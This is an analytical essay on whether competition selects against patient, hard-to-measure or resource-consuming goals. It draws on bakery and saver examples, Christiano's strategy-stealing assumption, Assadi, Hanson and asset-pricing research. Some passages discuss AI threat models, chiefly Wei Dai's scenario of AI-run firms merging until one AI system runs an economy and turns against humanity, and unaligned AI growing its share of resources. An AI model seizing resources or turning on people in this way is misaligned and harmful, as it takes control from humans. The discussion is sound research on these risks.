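# Short Time Horizons, Measurable Goals and Resource Accumulation: What Competition Selects Against

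## The claim that competition pushes out long-term human goals

Writers on economics, war and technology have long argued that competition can lead to outcomes that few people chose, because some kinds of actors gain ground on others. An argument of this form is a *competitive-drift argument*. For example, firms that pay low wages may undersell and replace firms that pay well, and states that spend heavily on armies may absorb states that spend on schools. Such arguments are now common in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), where the usual conclusion is that actors with long-term, humane goals will lose out to actors with narrower or more immediate ones.

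Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has made two claims that seem to conflict. In 2013 he wrote that natural selection favours patience, since people who care about the distant future have reason to save, invest and build up influence. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he warned that easily measured goals would come to determine society's course, in place of human intentions about the future.

Both claims may be true. An organisation that wants its country to be wiser in fifty years is patient, but nobody can check by next spring whether it is succeeding. It gains where competition rewards patience and loses where competition rewards results that an investor or a voter can verify. The phrase "long-term human goals" covers more than one property, so whether the two claims conflict depends on which property a particular contest selects for.

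### The argument in steps

Most competitive-drift arguments have the same skeleton:

1. Actors differ. People, firms and states want different things and pursue them in different ways.
2. Some of these differences affect how fast an actor's resources grow, whether the actor survives bad times, or how much support it receives from outsiders such as investors, voters, customers and regulators.
3. Shares shift. Actors with the favourable traits come to hold a larger fraction of all resources, and the others a smaller one.
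4. The surviving goals shape the future. Whoever holds most of the resources decides what most of them are for, whether or not many people wanted that at the start.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about growth, survival and support. Many differences between actors affect none of the three. For example, which football club a firm's owner follows doesn't affect the firm's market share. To conclude that competition pushes out humane goals, one has to show that holding them slows an actor's growth, shortens its life or drives away its supporters. The shift in shares also requires time and lasting traits. If a firm's aims change with every new chief executive, competition has no stable trait to act on.

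Two bakeries in one town each start with €100,000 of capital and earn 10 per cent a year on it. Anna, who owns one, wants to build the largest business she can and reinvests all her profit. Ben, who owns the other, wants a lively town and spends half his profit on a street festival every summer. A *principal* is a person, firm or state whose goals direct the work that others do on their behalf. Anna and Ben are principals, but their bakers and managers are not, as long as they carry out the owners' wishes.

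Anna's capital grows by 10 per cent a year and Ben's by 5 per cent. After twenty years she has about €673,000 and he has about €265,000, so her share of their combined capital has risen from 50 to 72 per cent. A principal's *resource share* is its fraction of all the money, computing power, territory and other means of influence in the world. *Selection* is a change in which principals hold resources, caused by differences in growth, survival or support from others. Anna and Ben's case is selection through growth. If a recession closed Ben's shop because he had kept no reserves, that would be selection through survival, and if the local bank lent only to Anna, that would be selection through outside support. All of this can happen even if nobody in the town dislikes festivals.

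Anna's capital is also *flexible influence*, meaning resources whose use a principal can decide later. At sixty she could sell up and endow a library. The money Ben spent in the third year is no longer flexible, because it has bought a festival. Influence in this sense covers much more than persuasion. In his replies to readers of *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano treats control of the military as a central example. Ben has had the twenty festivals he wanted, so his smaller share doesn't prove that he failed. It means that what happens in the town from then on depends more on Anna's wishes than on his.

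Suppose each owner now has an AI system that orders the flour, sets the prices and faithfully does what its owner wants. This is *obedient AI*. If something goes wrong in a world with only obedient AI, the cause must lie with the principals or their competition. The two systems are equally good and double the return on capital in both bakeries to 20 per cent. Ben still spends half his profit. After twenty years, with both systems doing exactly what their owners wanted, Anna holds 85 per cent of the joint capital, compared with 72 per cent without AI.

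### Change that nobody chose

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls the wider idea an *evolutionary future*, one in which competition between actors leads the world to develop "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". For a future to count, there must be a large and lasting difference between the actual course of events and the one the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand if they had been able to steer. Such a future could still turn out to be worth having.

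The definition excludes compromises that leave every party a little dissatisfied, because the parties would have accepted them as a bargain. It also excludes competition that someone sets up for a purpose, such as elections or a regulated market. Assadi leaves out extinction as well. Many extinction risks involve a failure to cooperate, but he is concerned with uncontrolled competition in a world that survives.

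His historical case is the spread of farming. Farming yields more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people, and they tended to win when growing populations brought them into conflict with hunter-gatherers over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they replaced, and Assadi doubts that most people would have voted for the change if they could have. He presents this as a plausible reading of the archaeological evidence rather than a settled one. The case nonetheless includes every step of the argument: a difference in practice affected population and military success, which changed who held the land and left a world of farmers.

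Assadi lists three ways competition can lead to such a future. It can change what actors want, change which type of actor dominates, or produce large externalities (costs that fall on people outside a transaction, such as pollution). Only the second is selection in the sense of the bakery example. If both bakeries emptied their waste into the river, the town would have an outcome that nobody chose, even though Anna and Ben kept equal shares.

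He then asks what could prevent an evolutionary future, and finds three candidates. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong coordination among many states could achieve the same by agreement. A strong defensive advantage would let each community ignore its rivals, since none of them could conquer it. If drift is inevitable when all three are absent, the probability of an evolutionary future cannot be lower than the probability that all three fail to appear:

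P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who puts each of these factors at one half must accept a probability of at least 12.5 per cent. Assadi argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility has to be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold, though he does not argue for particular numbers. The bound depends on the premise that uncontrolled competition would produce drift.

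Present-day evidence for that premise is mixed, as Assadi acknowledges. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and cheaper energy should make an economy more competitive. These countries have not disappeared. Assadi offers two reasons why competitive pressure may be weak only temporarily. Average wealth is far above subsistence, which lets societies make costly choices, but if resources are finite, population growth could eventually use up the surplus. Technology has also recently changed so fast that no set of institutions has had time to displace its rivals before conditions changed again. Both are conjectures about the very long run. For the coming decades, the nuclear example suggests that a society can remain at a competitive disadvantage for a long time without much harm.

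*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk on the blog beren.io, raises a different doubt. It argues that human values are not arbitrary, because they evolved through Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until resources are scarce, and that the same competition produced all the other complexity of life. If so, anyone who expects competition to remove humane goals has to explain why it would now work against what it once produced. The conditions may have changed. Selection gave the ancestors of whales their legs, for example, and later removed them when the animals lived in water. But the challenge is fair, and a competitive-drift argument has to say what has changed in order to meet it.

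### Disobedient AI and the competition between principals

Discussions of AI often conflate two questions: whether AI systems will do what their principals want, and whether competition will change which principals matter. A competitive-drift argument is about the second question, so it can be sound even if every AI system is obedient, as the bakery example shows. Evidence that many AI systems are disobedient would not be enough to establish it.

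The distinction is easy to miss because well-known texts discuss both questions. *What failure looks like* describes the consequences of failing at *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In that account, easily measured goals prevail over other goals partly because people train AI on measurable stand-ins for what they care about. But Christiano adds that machine learning will amplify social and institutional forces that already favour such goals. Those forces do not depend on AI systems disobeying their operators, so they would remain even if engineers solved intent alignment.

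Wei Dai replied to the post with other ways things could go wrong. In one, groups of people settle the universe with the help of their AI systems, and each group builds its own version of utopia, some of them terrible. Christiano classed this as a separate problem from intent alignment. In another, companies run by AI keep merging because AI systems do not bear the coordination costs that people do. Some countries try to prevent the mergers, but others allow them in order to get ahead of their rivals, until a single AI system runs a whole economy and turns against humanity.

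Christiano treated the merger story as something that makes alignment failures worse, whereas Dai thought it looked like a separate problem. Both are partly right, because rivalry between states explains why a country would permit the mergers, and the AI's disobedience explains how the story ends. If the AI were obedient, the same rivalry could still leave one very large company, or the government behind it, in control of the economy, and the outcome would then depend on what the people in charge wanted.

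In a 2025 talk (*Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes several versions of the worry that good values cannot compete. The hardest, in his view, is that good values may have inherent disadvantages against other value systems. His example of a rival is a value system whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Making AI obedient would not remove that disadvantage, because the rival's AI would be obedient too.

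### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (September 2019) also makes a serious argument that competition need not shift shares of resources at all. If unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals are not those of any human, controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest, one might hope that on average at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources would go to things humans like.

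The reasoning comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed total, so whatever one player gains the others lose. Suppose the humans form 99 groups, each with 1 per cent of the resources, and the AI has the remaining 1 per cent. If each group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry all 100 players can expect the same final share of 1 per cent. The human groups together can therefore expect 99 per cent.

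The example relies on the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which says that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a comparable strategy that would capture a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" here means copying. Christiano told Dai that he had meant it as a premise to adopt for the sake of argument, for example to show that a certain AI design would turn out acceptably if the premise held. Dai pointed out that the assumption concerns only how much influence people hold, not whether they use it well, and Christiano agreed that he worried about people who neither understand nor care about the long-run future.

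The player with 1 per cent in the symmetry argument could be any principal with any goals, not only an AI. If every principal can acquire influence equally well whatever it wants, goals make no difference to growth, survival or support, and the competitive-drift argument fails at its second step. Assadi's lower bound would also weaken, because even without a world government, coordination or defensive advantage, one kind of actor would not be certain to displace another. Externalities could still lead to a future that nobody chose. The assumption of equal ability can also fail, for instance when one side can gain by threatening to destroy what the other values.

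Even where it holds, it describes only what a principal *can* do. Ben has the same capital and the same return as Anna, so he could copy her by canceling the festival. He loses share because he would rather have the festival. The hunter-gatherers who took up farming did copy their rivals, and they kept a place on the land but gave up their way of life. How much a principal gives up by copying depends on the goal. Someone saving for a hospital that will open in 2060 can run her business exactly as Anna does until then and give up nothing she wants, whereas Ben would give up the festival in the first summer he copied Anna.

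## Three properties the claim runs together

Ben and the woman saving for a hospital both want something other than wealth, but only Ben loses ground to Anna. Calling their goals humane or long-term doesn't explain why. Competitive-drift arguments rely on three more specific properties: how heavily a principal discounts the future, how easily other people can measure progress towards its goal, and whether pursuing the goal builds up or uses up its resources. Each can vary while the other two stay fixed.

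### Definitions

A principal's *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which it values later results less than earlier ones, and a *patient* principal is one with a low rate. *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, a chapter on such preferences, gives the examples that people would rather treat themselves to dinner tonight than next week, and would rather visit the dentist next week than today. Economists usually hold that discounting can be rational if it is exponential, meaning that the rate stays constant. At a constant rate d, a result t years away is worth 1/(1 + d)^t as much as the same result today. Somebody who discounts at 1 per cent a year therefore values a festival twenty years away at 82 per cent of one this summer, and somebody who discounts at 10 per cent values it at 15 per cent.

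An observer can find out which side a principal is on by asking how much larger a result in ten years would have to be for the principal to choose it over one now, if both were certain. A principal with an annual discount rate of 1 per cent will wait for a result about a tenth larger. At 10 per cent, the later result has to be 2.6 times as large. Both results must be certain because a person may otherwise refuse to wait only out of fear that the later one won't arrive. The question should be put to whoever sets the goal, since a manager on a three-year contract may be in a hurry while the pension fund that owns the company is not.

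Some principals have inconsistent preferences about the future. *Humans are not agents* describes a person who doesn't want to live beyond a hundred but will want, every year, to live another year. If he always acts on the yearly wish, he will live forever, despite his long-run wish. A parliament that postpones the same tax reform by a year, every year, is in a similar position. A single discount rate is at best a rough summary of such preferences.

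*Measurability* is how quickly, cheaply and accurately people can score progress towards a goal. The test is whether a sceptical stranger with a small budget could find out by next year if you have made progress. A chain of shops that wants more customers passes this test, but a school that wants its pupils to become good parents does not.

A measurement can be fast and cheap without being accurate. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, discusses CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime and police activity, which influences officers' pay and promotion. Relying on a podcast, he reports that in one year the official crime rate in New York was down by 80 per cent, while officers interviewed put the real fall at about 40 per cent. Reported crime is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure, here the safety of the city. The figure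 arrived quickly and cost little, but officers had a reason to keep it low. Measurability also depends on the instruments available. Satellites have made it much easier to check whether a forest is growing, without changing what its owners want.

Pursuing a *resource-building goal* leaves the principal with more resources than before, while pursuing a *resource-consuming goal* uses up resources that do not return. The test is whether the work itself, after a successful year, would leave the principal with more resources or fewer. Gifts from admirers don't count, because they come from outside the work. The return must also reach the principal. A free school may make a whole town richer while its founder becomes poorer, so for the founder it is a resource-consuming goal, which doesn't imply that the money was wasted.

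Carlsmith worries about growth-seeking rivals with values he calls "locust-like", and these rivals have the purest resource-building goals. Locusts turn what they eat into more locusts, which then eat more, so the swarm's resources grow as it feeds. The name can mislead, because locusts are better known for using things up.

Two possible answers to each of three questions give eight combinations:

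| Discounting | Progress | Resources | A principal of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Easy to measure | Builds | A state investment fund that wants the largest possible capital in fifty years |
| Patient | Easy to measure | Consumes | A foundation that wants to restore 10,000 hectares of forest by 2100 and will never sell the timber |
| Patient | Hard to measure | Builds | A family publisher that wants to be the most trusted name in its trade when the grandchildren take over |
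| Patient | Hard to measure | Consumes | A trust that keeps a language alive |
| Impatient | Easy to measure | Builds | A founder who wants the highest possible price for her company when she sells it in two years |
| Impatient | Easy to measure | Consumes | A retired couple who want to visit fifty countries as soon as they can |
| Impatient | Hard to measure | Builds | A party leader who wants her colleagues' loyalty before this year's leadership vote |
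| Impatient | Hard to measure | Consumes | A host who wants her guests to have a wonderful evening |

Some of the placements are debatable. The publisher's reputation, for example, is easier to measure if its readers answer surveys honestly. Some combinations are also much rarer than others, but one possible case in each row is enough to show that no two of the properties determine the third. A patient actor with a hard-to-measure goal may be a language trust that spends its endowment or a publisher that grows richer as its reputation improves.

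### Keeping account of resources

To find out which properties a given kind of competition penalises, one has to follow the resources. The accounting used from here on is plain bookkeeping, and it isn't anybody's theory of competition or of AI. In a given year, a principal's resources grow at the rate

g = r + f − c

where r is the return on what it owns, f is the net inflow from outside allocators, and c is what it spends without return, all as fractions of its resources. An *outside allocator* is an investor, voter, customer or regulator who decides how many resources a principal receives. Grants and new investment raise f, and fines lower it. Customers need a convention, since they also pay for ordinary purchases. Normal trading profit belongs in r, and f records the customers who come or stay away because of what the principal stands for, as in a boycott.

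Anna and Ben both have r = 10 per cent, but Ben's festival gives him a c of 5 per cent, so his g is half of hers. If the town council gave him a yearly grant worth 5 per cent of his capital, his f would cancel his c, and his capital would grow as fast as Anna's without his giving up any festivals.

A principal's share of all resources, x, depends on how its growth compares with everybody else's:

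rate of change of x = x × (g − average g)

The average weights each principal's rate by its share. When Anna and Ben each hold half, the average is 7.5 per cent and Anna's share rises by about 1.2 percentage points a year. By the time she holds 72 per cent, the average has risen towards her own rate, and her share rises by about one point a year. A principal can get richer every year and still lose share, as Ben does.

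The equation also explains why AI widened the gap between the bakeries. The AI systems doubled r, which gave both owners ten more points of return. Ben spends half his profit on the festival, so his c doubled too, and the difference between the two growth rates rose from five points to ten. If he had instead kept the festival at 5 per cent of his capital, the shares would have moved at about the same speed as before.

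Biologists and game theorists use an equation of the same form, the replicator equation, to describe how strategies spread in a population. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, applies it to groups with different values. In one of his runs, people who care about the long-run future and hold broadly decent values start at 1 per cent of the population and multiply at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics, who also care about the long-run future but want something terrible from it, start at 0.2 per cent and multiply at 1.8. Everybody else has short horizons and multiplies at 1. The decent group's share climbs to just over 20 per cent, then shrinks as the growing share of fanatics raises the average rate above 1.5. Crawford chose these rates for illustration and doesn't expect any fanatical group to keep such an advantage permanently. But the run shows that a trait can help its holders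 against one set of competitors and fail to protect them against another.

Crawford concedes that once such a model weights people by their influence, everything depends on a rate that is extremely hard to estimate. The same holds for g. The bookkeeping is true by definition, so it cannot predict anything without an explanation of how a goal affects r, f or c.

Ruin has to be treated separately, because g describes growth only while a principal lasts. Suppose a firm grows at 10 per cent a year and runs a 2 per cent risk each year of losing everything. It matches Anna's growth in every year it survives, but its chance of surviving twenty years is about two in three.

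Competition can therefore select against a property only if the property lowers r or f, raises c, or makes ruin more likely. None of the three properties is itself a term in the formula. A high discount rate, for instance, does not by itself reduce a principal's share, but it can do so if it leads the principal to spend more now, turn down investments that pay late, deter outside allocators or take reckless risks.

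### Why people merge the three

In ordinary life the properties often occur together, because goals that mature late tend to give few signals along the way. A shopkeeper who wants higher sales gets a figure every month, or 600 in fifty years. An organisation that wants its country to be wiser in fifty years may get one doubtful figure at the end. People who think about the distant future therefore often have goals that are hard to measure. But the forest foundation works towards 2100 and can publish an accurate count of hectares every year. The dinner host knows within hours how her evening went, yet she couldn't prove it to a stranger.

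Christiano allows for the same separation in his list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. One of them is that society might end up optimising "generalizations of short-term metrics" because doing so makes large groups of people more effective. He says "generalizations" because he thinks an exclusive focus on short-term metrics can fix itself over the very long run. Presumably, groups with a longer view would outgrow the others. But a group that maximised a company's market value over a century would be patient and still neglect everything that market value leaves out. Lukas Finnveden, who sorted Christiano's list in a comment, also separated the two. He put the advantage of goals that are easy to check under one heading and the fact that people want things besides long-term influence under another.

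Money is easy to count, and a principal can use it for almost anything. A firm that maximises profit therefore has a goal that is both easy to measure and resource-building. Because firms are the stock example of competitors, the two properties are easily confused, but the link between them is much weaker outside business. A charity can count exactly how many children it has vaccinated, but every vaccination leaves it with less money. Her colleagues' loyalty is a resource a party leader depends on, but nobody can tell how much of it she has until they vote. A profit-seeking firm may also invest heavily in its reputation, which it can measure only poorly, because the reputation will bring in money later.

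Onlookers can see spending but not a discount rate, which is a fact about what somebody would choose, so they tend to infer impatience from spending and patience from saving. Economists have a formula that links the discount rate to the rate of spending, and under its assumptions patient people spend less. But the inference fails for Ben, who may value his twentieth festival exactly as much as his first. He spends every year because money saved this summer cannot buy the town this summer's festival. His goal isn't *deferrable*, meaning that later spending wouldn't serve it as well as present spending. The language trust has to pay teachers now, while the last fluent speakers are alive, to benefit children who will be born after 2050. Conversely, the founder who plans to sell her company in two years may reinvest every penny until then. She looks as patient as Anna, though she doesn't care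 what happens to the company after the sale.

### What "short-term" can mean

The term "short-term" can cause confusion even in a careful discussion. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano defended the idea of an AI that serves its user's short-term preferences and still keeps up with rivals that pursue long-term plans. This puzzled Wei Dai, because in Christiano's earlier writing such preferences had been small matters, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday, and now they seemed to include the wish to acquire flexible influence. Dai suspected that the vague term let Christiano unintentionally think of narrow preferences when arguing that the AI was safe and much broader ones when arguing that it was competitive.

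Issa Rice, who was also confused, drew up a list of six ways in which preferences can be short or long:

1. *Time.* Short preferences concern the near future, or give the present more weight than the future.
2. *Acts or goals.* In the short sense, an AI does what its user would judge to be the best next action. In the long sense, it has a goal and shapes the future towards it in an open-ended way.
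3. *Reflection.* What people want now is short, and what they would want after a great deal more thought is long.
4. *Search.* A short search for plans is limited and misses surprising consequences that a longer one would find.
5. *De dicto or de re.* Philosophers use these terms to distinguish wanting something under a description, such as "whatever my user prefers", from wanting the particular thing that fits the description. Rice wasn't sure that this differed from the distinctions about acts and reflection.
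6. *Understanding.* A plan is short if a person can follow the reasons for it unaided, and long if the person can only evaluate it through some procedure, with AI assistants to help.

Only the entry on time concerns the discount rate. The entry on understanding comes closest to covering measurability, but it is about plans rather than progress. Nothing on the list distinguishes goals that build resources from goals that consume them.

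Christiano answered that by "short" he meant only the entries on time and on acts, and that "short" and "long" seemed poor words for the others. Abram Demski then objected to the entry on time. He argued that people like the taste of sweets and avoid them only because of the later effects, so an AI that served their preferences about the near future would conclude that they want sweets. Christiano replied that he meant preferences about the near future that already take later consequences into account. His usual examples of these were control, knowledge and resource acquisition.

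In this sense, a short-term preference might be the wish to have more money next year and to keep control of it. Anna has that wish, and so do the woman saving for a hospital and the founder who plans to sell in two years, even though their discount rates are very different. So if AI serves "short-term preferences", it doesn't follow that the long-term future will lose out, because the phrase describes what people ask for next and not how much they care about later.

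The opposite mistake is to see short horizons wherever an institution neglects something important. Clarke's essay asks whether a world in which AI systems pursue easily measured proxies could become permanent. Under the heading of short-term incentives, he discusses the crime-prediction algorithms that some US police departments use, which he describes as biased against people of colour. He argues that nobody knows how to make an algorithm pursue fairness, because fairness is hard to measure. Departments have crime-rate targets and limited budgets, and a cheap algorithm meets those targets better than extra staff who think through questions of bias. A chief who recognised the problem could not easily correct it, because reported crime would probably rise and the chief's career would suffer.

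Rohin Shah, who agreed with most of the essay, doubted that this was clearly a case of short-term incentives. He asked whether somebody with dictatorial power, after considering the long-term effects, would choose lower crime and costs with a biased algorithm, or higher crime and costs with only the bias of human officers. It wasn't obvious to him that they would choose the human officers, though he said he knew very little about the scale of the problem. Clarke agreed that it may sometimes be better to use an algorithm with an easily measured goal than people with the wrong goals. He added that whoever decides should also consider whether the choice would entrench the algorithm or set a precedent, because similar choices could do more harm once the systems are more capable.

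Neither of them gave figures for crime, costs or bias, so we can't tell from the exchange whether the departments chose badly. But separating the properties makes it clearer what drove the choice. If the city appointed the chief for thirty years but kept setting her budget by reported crime, she would still have a reason to keep the algorithm, however much she cared about the distant future, because dropping it would lower her department's f. If she had to leave in two years but the city scored fairness as promptly and accurately as burglaries, she would have much less reason to ignore the bias, even with such a short horizon.

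## Whether competition works against patient principals

The effect of patience is easiest to study in a principal who depends on nobody else. Suppose two people live on their own investments, earn the same return, run no risk of ruin and receive no money from outside allocators. It is easy to prove that the more patient one eventually holds almost all of their combined wealth.

### Two savers

Economists often assume that a person has logarithmic utility, so every doubling of her spending is worth the same to her, whether from €10,000 to €20,000 a year or from €100,000 to €200,000. Let W be her wealth, C her yearly spending, r the return on her wealth and ρ (rho) her discount rate, with interest compounding continuously. Her wealth changes at the rate rW − C, and she wants to maximize the discounted total of ln C over all future years.

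1. An extra euro of spending at time t is worth e^(−ρt)/C(t) to her. The more she already spends, the less the extra euro matters.
2. A euro that she invests today becomes e^(rt) euros at time t. On the best plan she cannot gain by moving a euro in either direction, so e^(rt) × e^(−ρt)/C(t) = 1/C(0). Her spending therefore grows at the rate r − ρ.
3. All her future spending, discounted at the rate of return, must add up to her present wealth. The sum is C(0)/ρ, so C(0) = ρW(0).
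4. The same reasoning holds at every later date. She always spends the fraction ρ of her wealth, and her wealth grows at r − ρ.

In the bookkeeping of the previous section, f is zero, c equals ρ, and g is r − ρ.

Suppose Clara discounts the future at 1 per cent a year and David at 4 per cent. Both start with €100,000 and earn 5 per cent. After fifty years Clara has about €739,000 and David €165,000, so she holds 82 per cent of their joint wealth. After a hundred years she has nearly €5.5 million, he has €272,000, and her share is 95 per cent. But she spends less than David for the first 46 years, starting at a quarter of what he spends.

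Whatever the return is, their growth rates differ by 3 percentage points, the same as their discount rates. An AI system that doubled the return for both would make them richer but would not speed up Clara's rise, although it did speed up Anna's.

The speed of the result depends on logarithmic utility, which is a convenient assumption. The *intertemporal elasticity of substitution* measures how readily people shift spending between years, and it equals one with logarithmic utility. At an elasticity of one half, wealth grows at half of r − ρ, and Clara needs a hundred years instead of fifty to reach 82 per cent. She also needs a goal that can be deferred, which the language trust doesn't have even though it is patient.

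### Long views and what they cost

Christiano's 2013 argument that selection favours patience generalises from cases like Clara's. In his example, one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the rival expands, she will expand too, or find allies to stop him, before she starts making people happy. Selection then acts on how much principals care about the future and hardly at all on what they want from it.

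He wrote that patient investors accumulate more, and that people who care about the future may have more children to influence it. In government, people who care about the state a century from now will use their political influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win today's disputes. He called this pattern "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

Only the finance case follows from the derivation. Children may not share their parents' aims, and political influence doesn't compound like capital. A party that gives up victories this year for the sake of the next century may lose voters, which lowers its f. Christiano knew that history doesn't look much like his prediction. He thought this was partly because animals, and for the most part people, don't reason backwards from distant goals. He also thought that organisations that value growth for its own sake expand more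 easily than those that have to keep deciding to grow for some further purpose.

The economist Robin Hanson agrees that the future belongs to people with long views, but he draws the less comfortable lesson that a longer view brings more pressure to compete. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he points out that someone who cares only about the next 24 hours needs to avoid falling off a cliff, but doesn't need to work, eat or even drink. Someone who cares about the next decade has to hold a job and keep her friends. A nation dealing with a two-year pandemic can neglect its debts and schools, but one that wants to prosper for a century must worry about both, and about how it compares with its rivals. A firm with slightly higher costs than its competitors will probably survive the year but may not survive several decades.

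A long horizon therefore makes all of a principal's other weaknesses matter more. If Clara earned one percentage point less than her rivals, she would lose 1 per cent of her relative position after a year and 63 per cent after a century. Hanson complains that most people who claim to take a long view debate what they want and assume that somebody will bring competition under control. He suspects that they talk about the long term mainly to signal their values to associates.

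His *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* raises a puzzle: if competition favors patience, patient owners should hold most wealth by now. In the example of the two savers, Clara eventually owns nearly everything, so total wealth grows at r minus her discount rate, and the return exceeds the growth rate by only 1 percentage point. Hanson observes that actual rates of return have long been well above growth rates, and he treats this as perhaps the strongest evidence that people neglect the future. Part of the gap compensates for risk, so it overstates how impatient wealth-holders are, but it's still hard to reconcile with patient principals already holding most wealth.

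Hanson considers three explanations. The first is that a child carries half of a parent's genes, so evolution should have led people to discount by a factor of about two per generation, or roughly 2.5 per cent a year. The second is that people are bad at long-term plans and cannot trust others to carry them out. The third, which he favours, is that cultures have learned to act for the long term in only a few areas, such as religious conversion, and haven't yet found a general method. If the third is right, the selection that Christiano described is real but slow, and has had much less time than it needs.

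### Why Christiano calls the advantage one-time

Christiano's eleventh way in which the strategy-stealing assumption could fail is that people want things besides long-run influence. Suppose that unaligned AI has 1 per cent of all resources and puts all of it into the long-run future, while humans have 99 per cent and put in only a tenth of theirs. The AI then contributes 1 part and the humans 9.9, so the AI's share of the resources shaping the long run is 9.2 per cent.

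Christiano wrote that this may give unaligned AI "a one-time advantage" without changing the basic dynamics. The humans divide their resources only once, spending nine tenths on the present and investing the rest, which then grows as fast as the AI's resources. The AI's share therefore rises from 1 to 9.2 per cent and stays there.

Clara and David's case is different because David spends a larger share of his wealth than Clara every year. If the AI had Clara's discount rate and humanity had David's, the AI's share would start at 1 per cent, pass 9.2 per cent after about 77 years and reach half after about 153. The AI's advantage is one-time only if people can set resources aside for the long run and then leave them alone. If they drew on their savings a second time and again kept only a tenth, the AI would hold half of the long-run resources, and a third time would give it 91 per cent. People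 who made a new exception each year would lose nearly everything.

Wei Dai found the answer "too glib" for another reason. He argued that if people would, after careful thought, wish they had cared more about the long term, then even one such loss could waste much of the future's potential. Christiano replied that he was particularly concerned about people handing their resources to an AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

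He also remarked that a majority could tax savers. A flat tax on wealth lowers Clara's and David's growth rates equally, so it would not stop Clara's rise unless the proceeds went disproportionately to people who save less. If a state took 2 per cent of their wealth each year and divided the money equally between them, and each kept spending the same fraction of wealth as before, Clara's share would settle at about 77 per cent instead of approaching 100.

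Straub and Werning (2020) showed that the standard models don't support the once widely held view that governments should not tax capital in the long run. In one of the main models, the best long-run tax is positive and substantial whenever the intertemporal elasticity is below one. When the elasticity is above one, the best tax falls to zero, but possibly only after centuries of high rates. A majority could therefore have good economic reasons to tax savers, but it would have to do so before the savers' share of wealth grows so large that they have the power to refuse.

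### How patient principals lose

The example of the two savers leaves out everything that could take Clara's wealth or stop her heirs from following her plan. To find out whether competition penalises patience itself, one can imagine each kind of loss happening to someone in Clara's position but with David's discount rate.

Ruin is the simplest risk. Suppose Clara and David each face a 2 per cent yearly risk of losing everything. This may frustrate Clara more, since more of what she wants lies in years she may not reach, and it would be sensible for her to spend faster. With logarithmic utility, the yearly risk adds to the discount rate, so she would spend 3 per cent of her wealth a year instead of 1, and he would spend 6 per cent instead of 4, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

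Patience can lead to ruin indirectly. A patient person may borrow money to plant a forest that pays off in sixty years, and the bank may call in the loan in the third year. Her mistake is holding an asset she can't sell while owing a debt she has to pay. An impatient speculator who bought the same forest with the same loan, hoping for a quick sale, would lose it too. A patient owner has more reason than the speculator does to keep cash in reserve, because she has more years to protect.

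The danger is greater when the money belongs to someone else. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) studied traders who buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. In their first example, two contracts for the same German government bonds are priced at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks as security. If both prices move to 242,500, he collects 2,500 marks from each exchange. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, he has to pay 5,000 marks at once. He has to close the trade at a loss unless he has enough money to wait until the prices meet, as they eventually must, and take his profit.

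Most such traders manage other people's money. The clients cannot follow the trade and see only that their manager has lost money, so they may conclude that he is less able than they thought and withdraw their funds. Shleifer and Vishny put this into a model with three periods:

1. An asset is worth 1. The managers know this, their clients do not, and the price is certain to reach 1 in the third period.
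2. In the first period, pessimistic traders push the price down. The managers have 0.2 to invest and put all of it into the asset, and the price settles at 0.9.
3. In the second period the pessimism deepens and the price falls to 0.7636, a loss of about 15 per cent.
4. For every unit that the managers lose, their clients withdraw another fifth of a unit. The managers' funds fall from 0.2 to 0.1636, and they have to sell some of their holdings.
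5. Anyone who buys in the second period earns 31 per cent by the third, whereas buyers in the first period earn 11 per cent. The managers have the least money when the opportunity is best.

The managers' best choice is to invest fully as long as they think the chance of a further fall is below about 35 per cent, so full investment isn't reckless even if it turns out to be a mistake.

With these numbers the damage is modest, since the managers sell only about 4 per cent of their holdings. But the result is very sensitive to how the clients react. By the same equations, if the clients withdrew two further units for every unit lost, and the managers were again fully invested, the price would fall to 0.6 and the managers would have nothing left.

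Shleifer and Vishny describe something similar among investors in American commercial banks in 1990 and 1991. As bank shares fell, many investors who look for underpriced companies bought heavily. Prices kept falling, the investors lost most of the money they managed, and they had to sell, which depressed prices further. Bank shares later earned very high returns, but many of the funds no longer existed.

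The managers' discount rates don't affect the outcome, since a manager who cared about nothing beyond the third period would lose the same clients as one who cared about the next century. Clara, who invests her own money and keeps some in cash, gains because she can buy at 0.7636 from managers who have to sell. The loss falls on people whose resources depend on outside allocators who can judge them only by interim results, so the problem is partly one of measurability.

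Shleifer and Vishny expect established funds with a long reputation to keep more of their clients after a loss and so earn more over the long run. Contracts can also stop clients from leaving. Some hedge funds lock in clients' money for one to three years, and investors in closed-end funds can never demand theirs back. Such arrangements are uncommon because they can leave clients stuck with a bad manager. In 1993, closed-end funds held about $20 billion of American shares, compared with $617 billion in ordinary mutual funds. The pension researcher Ambachtsheer (2014) similarly argues that long-term investment by large investors creates wealth but that powerful short-term forces impede it.

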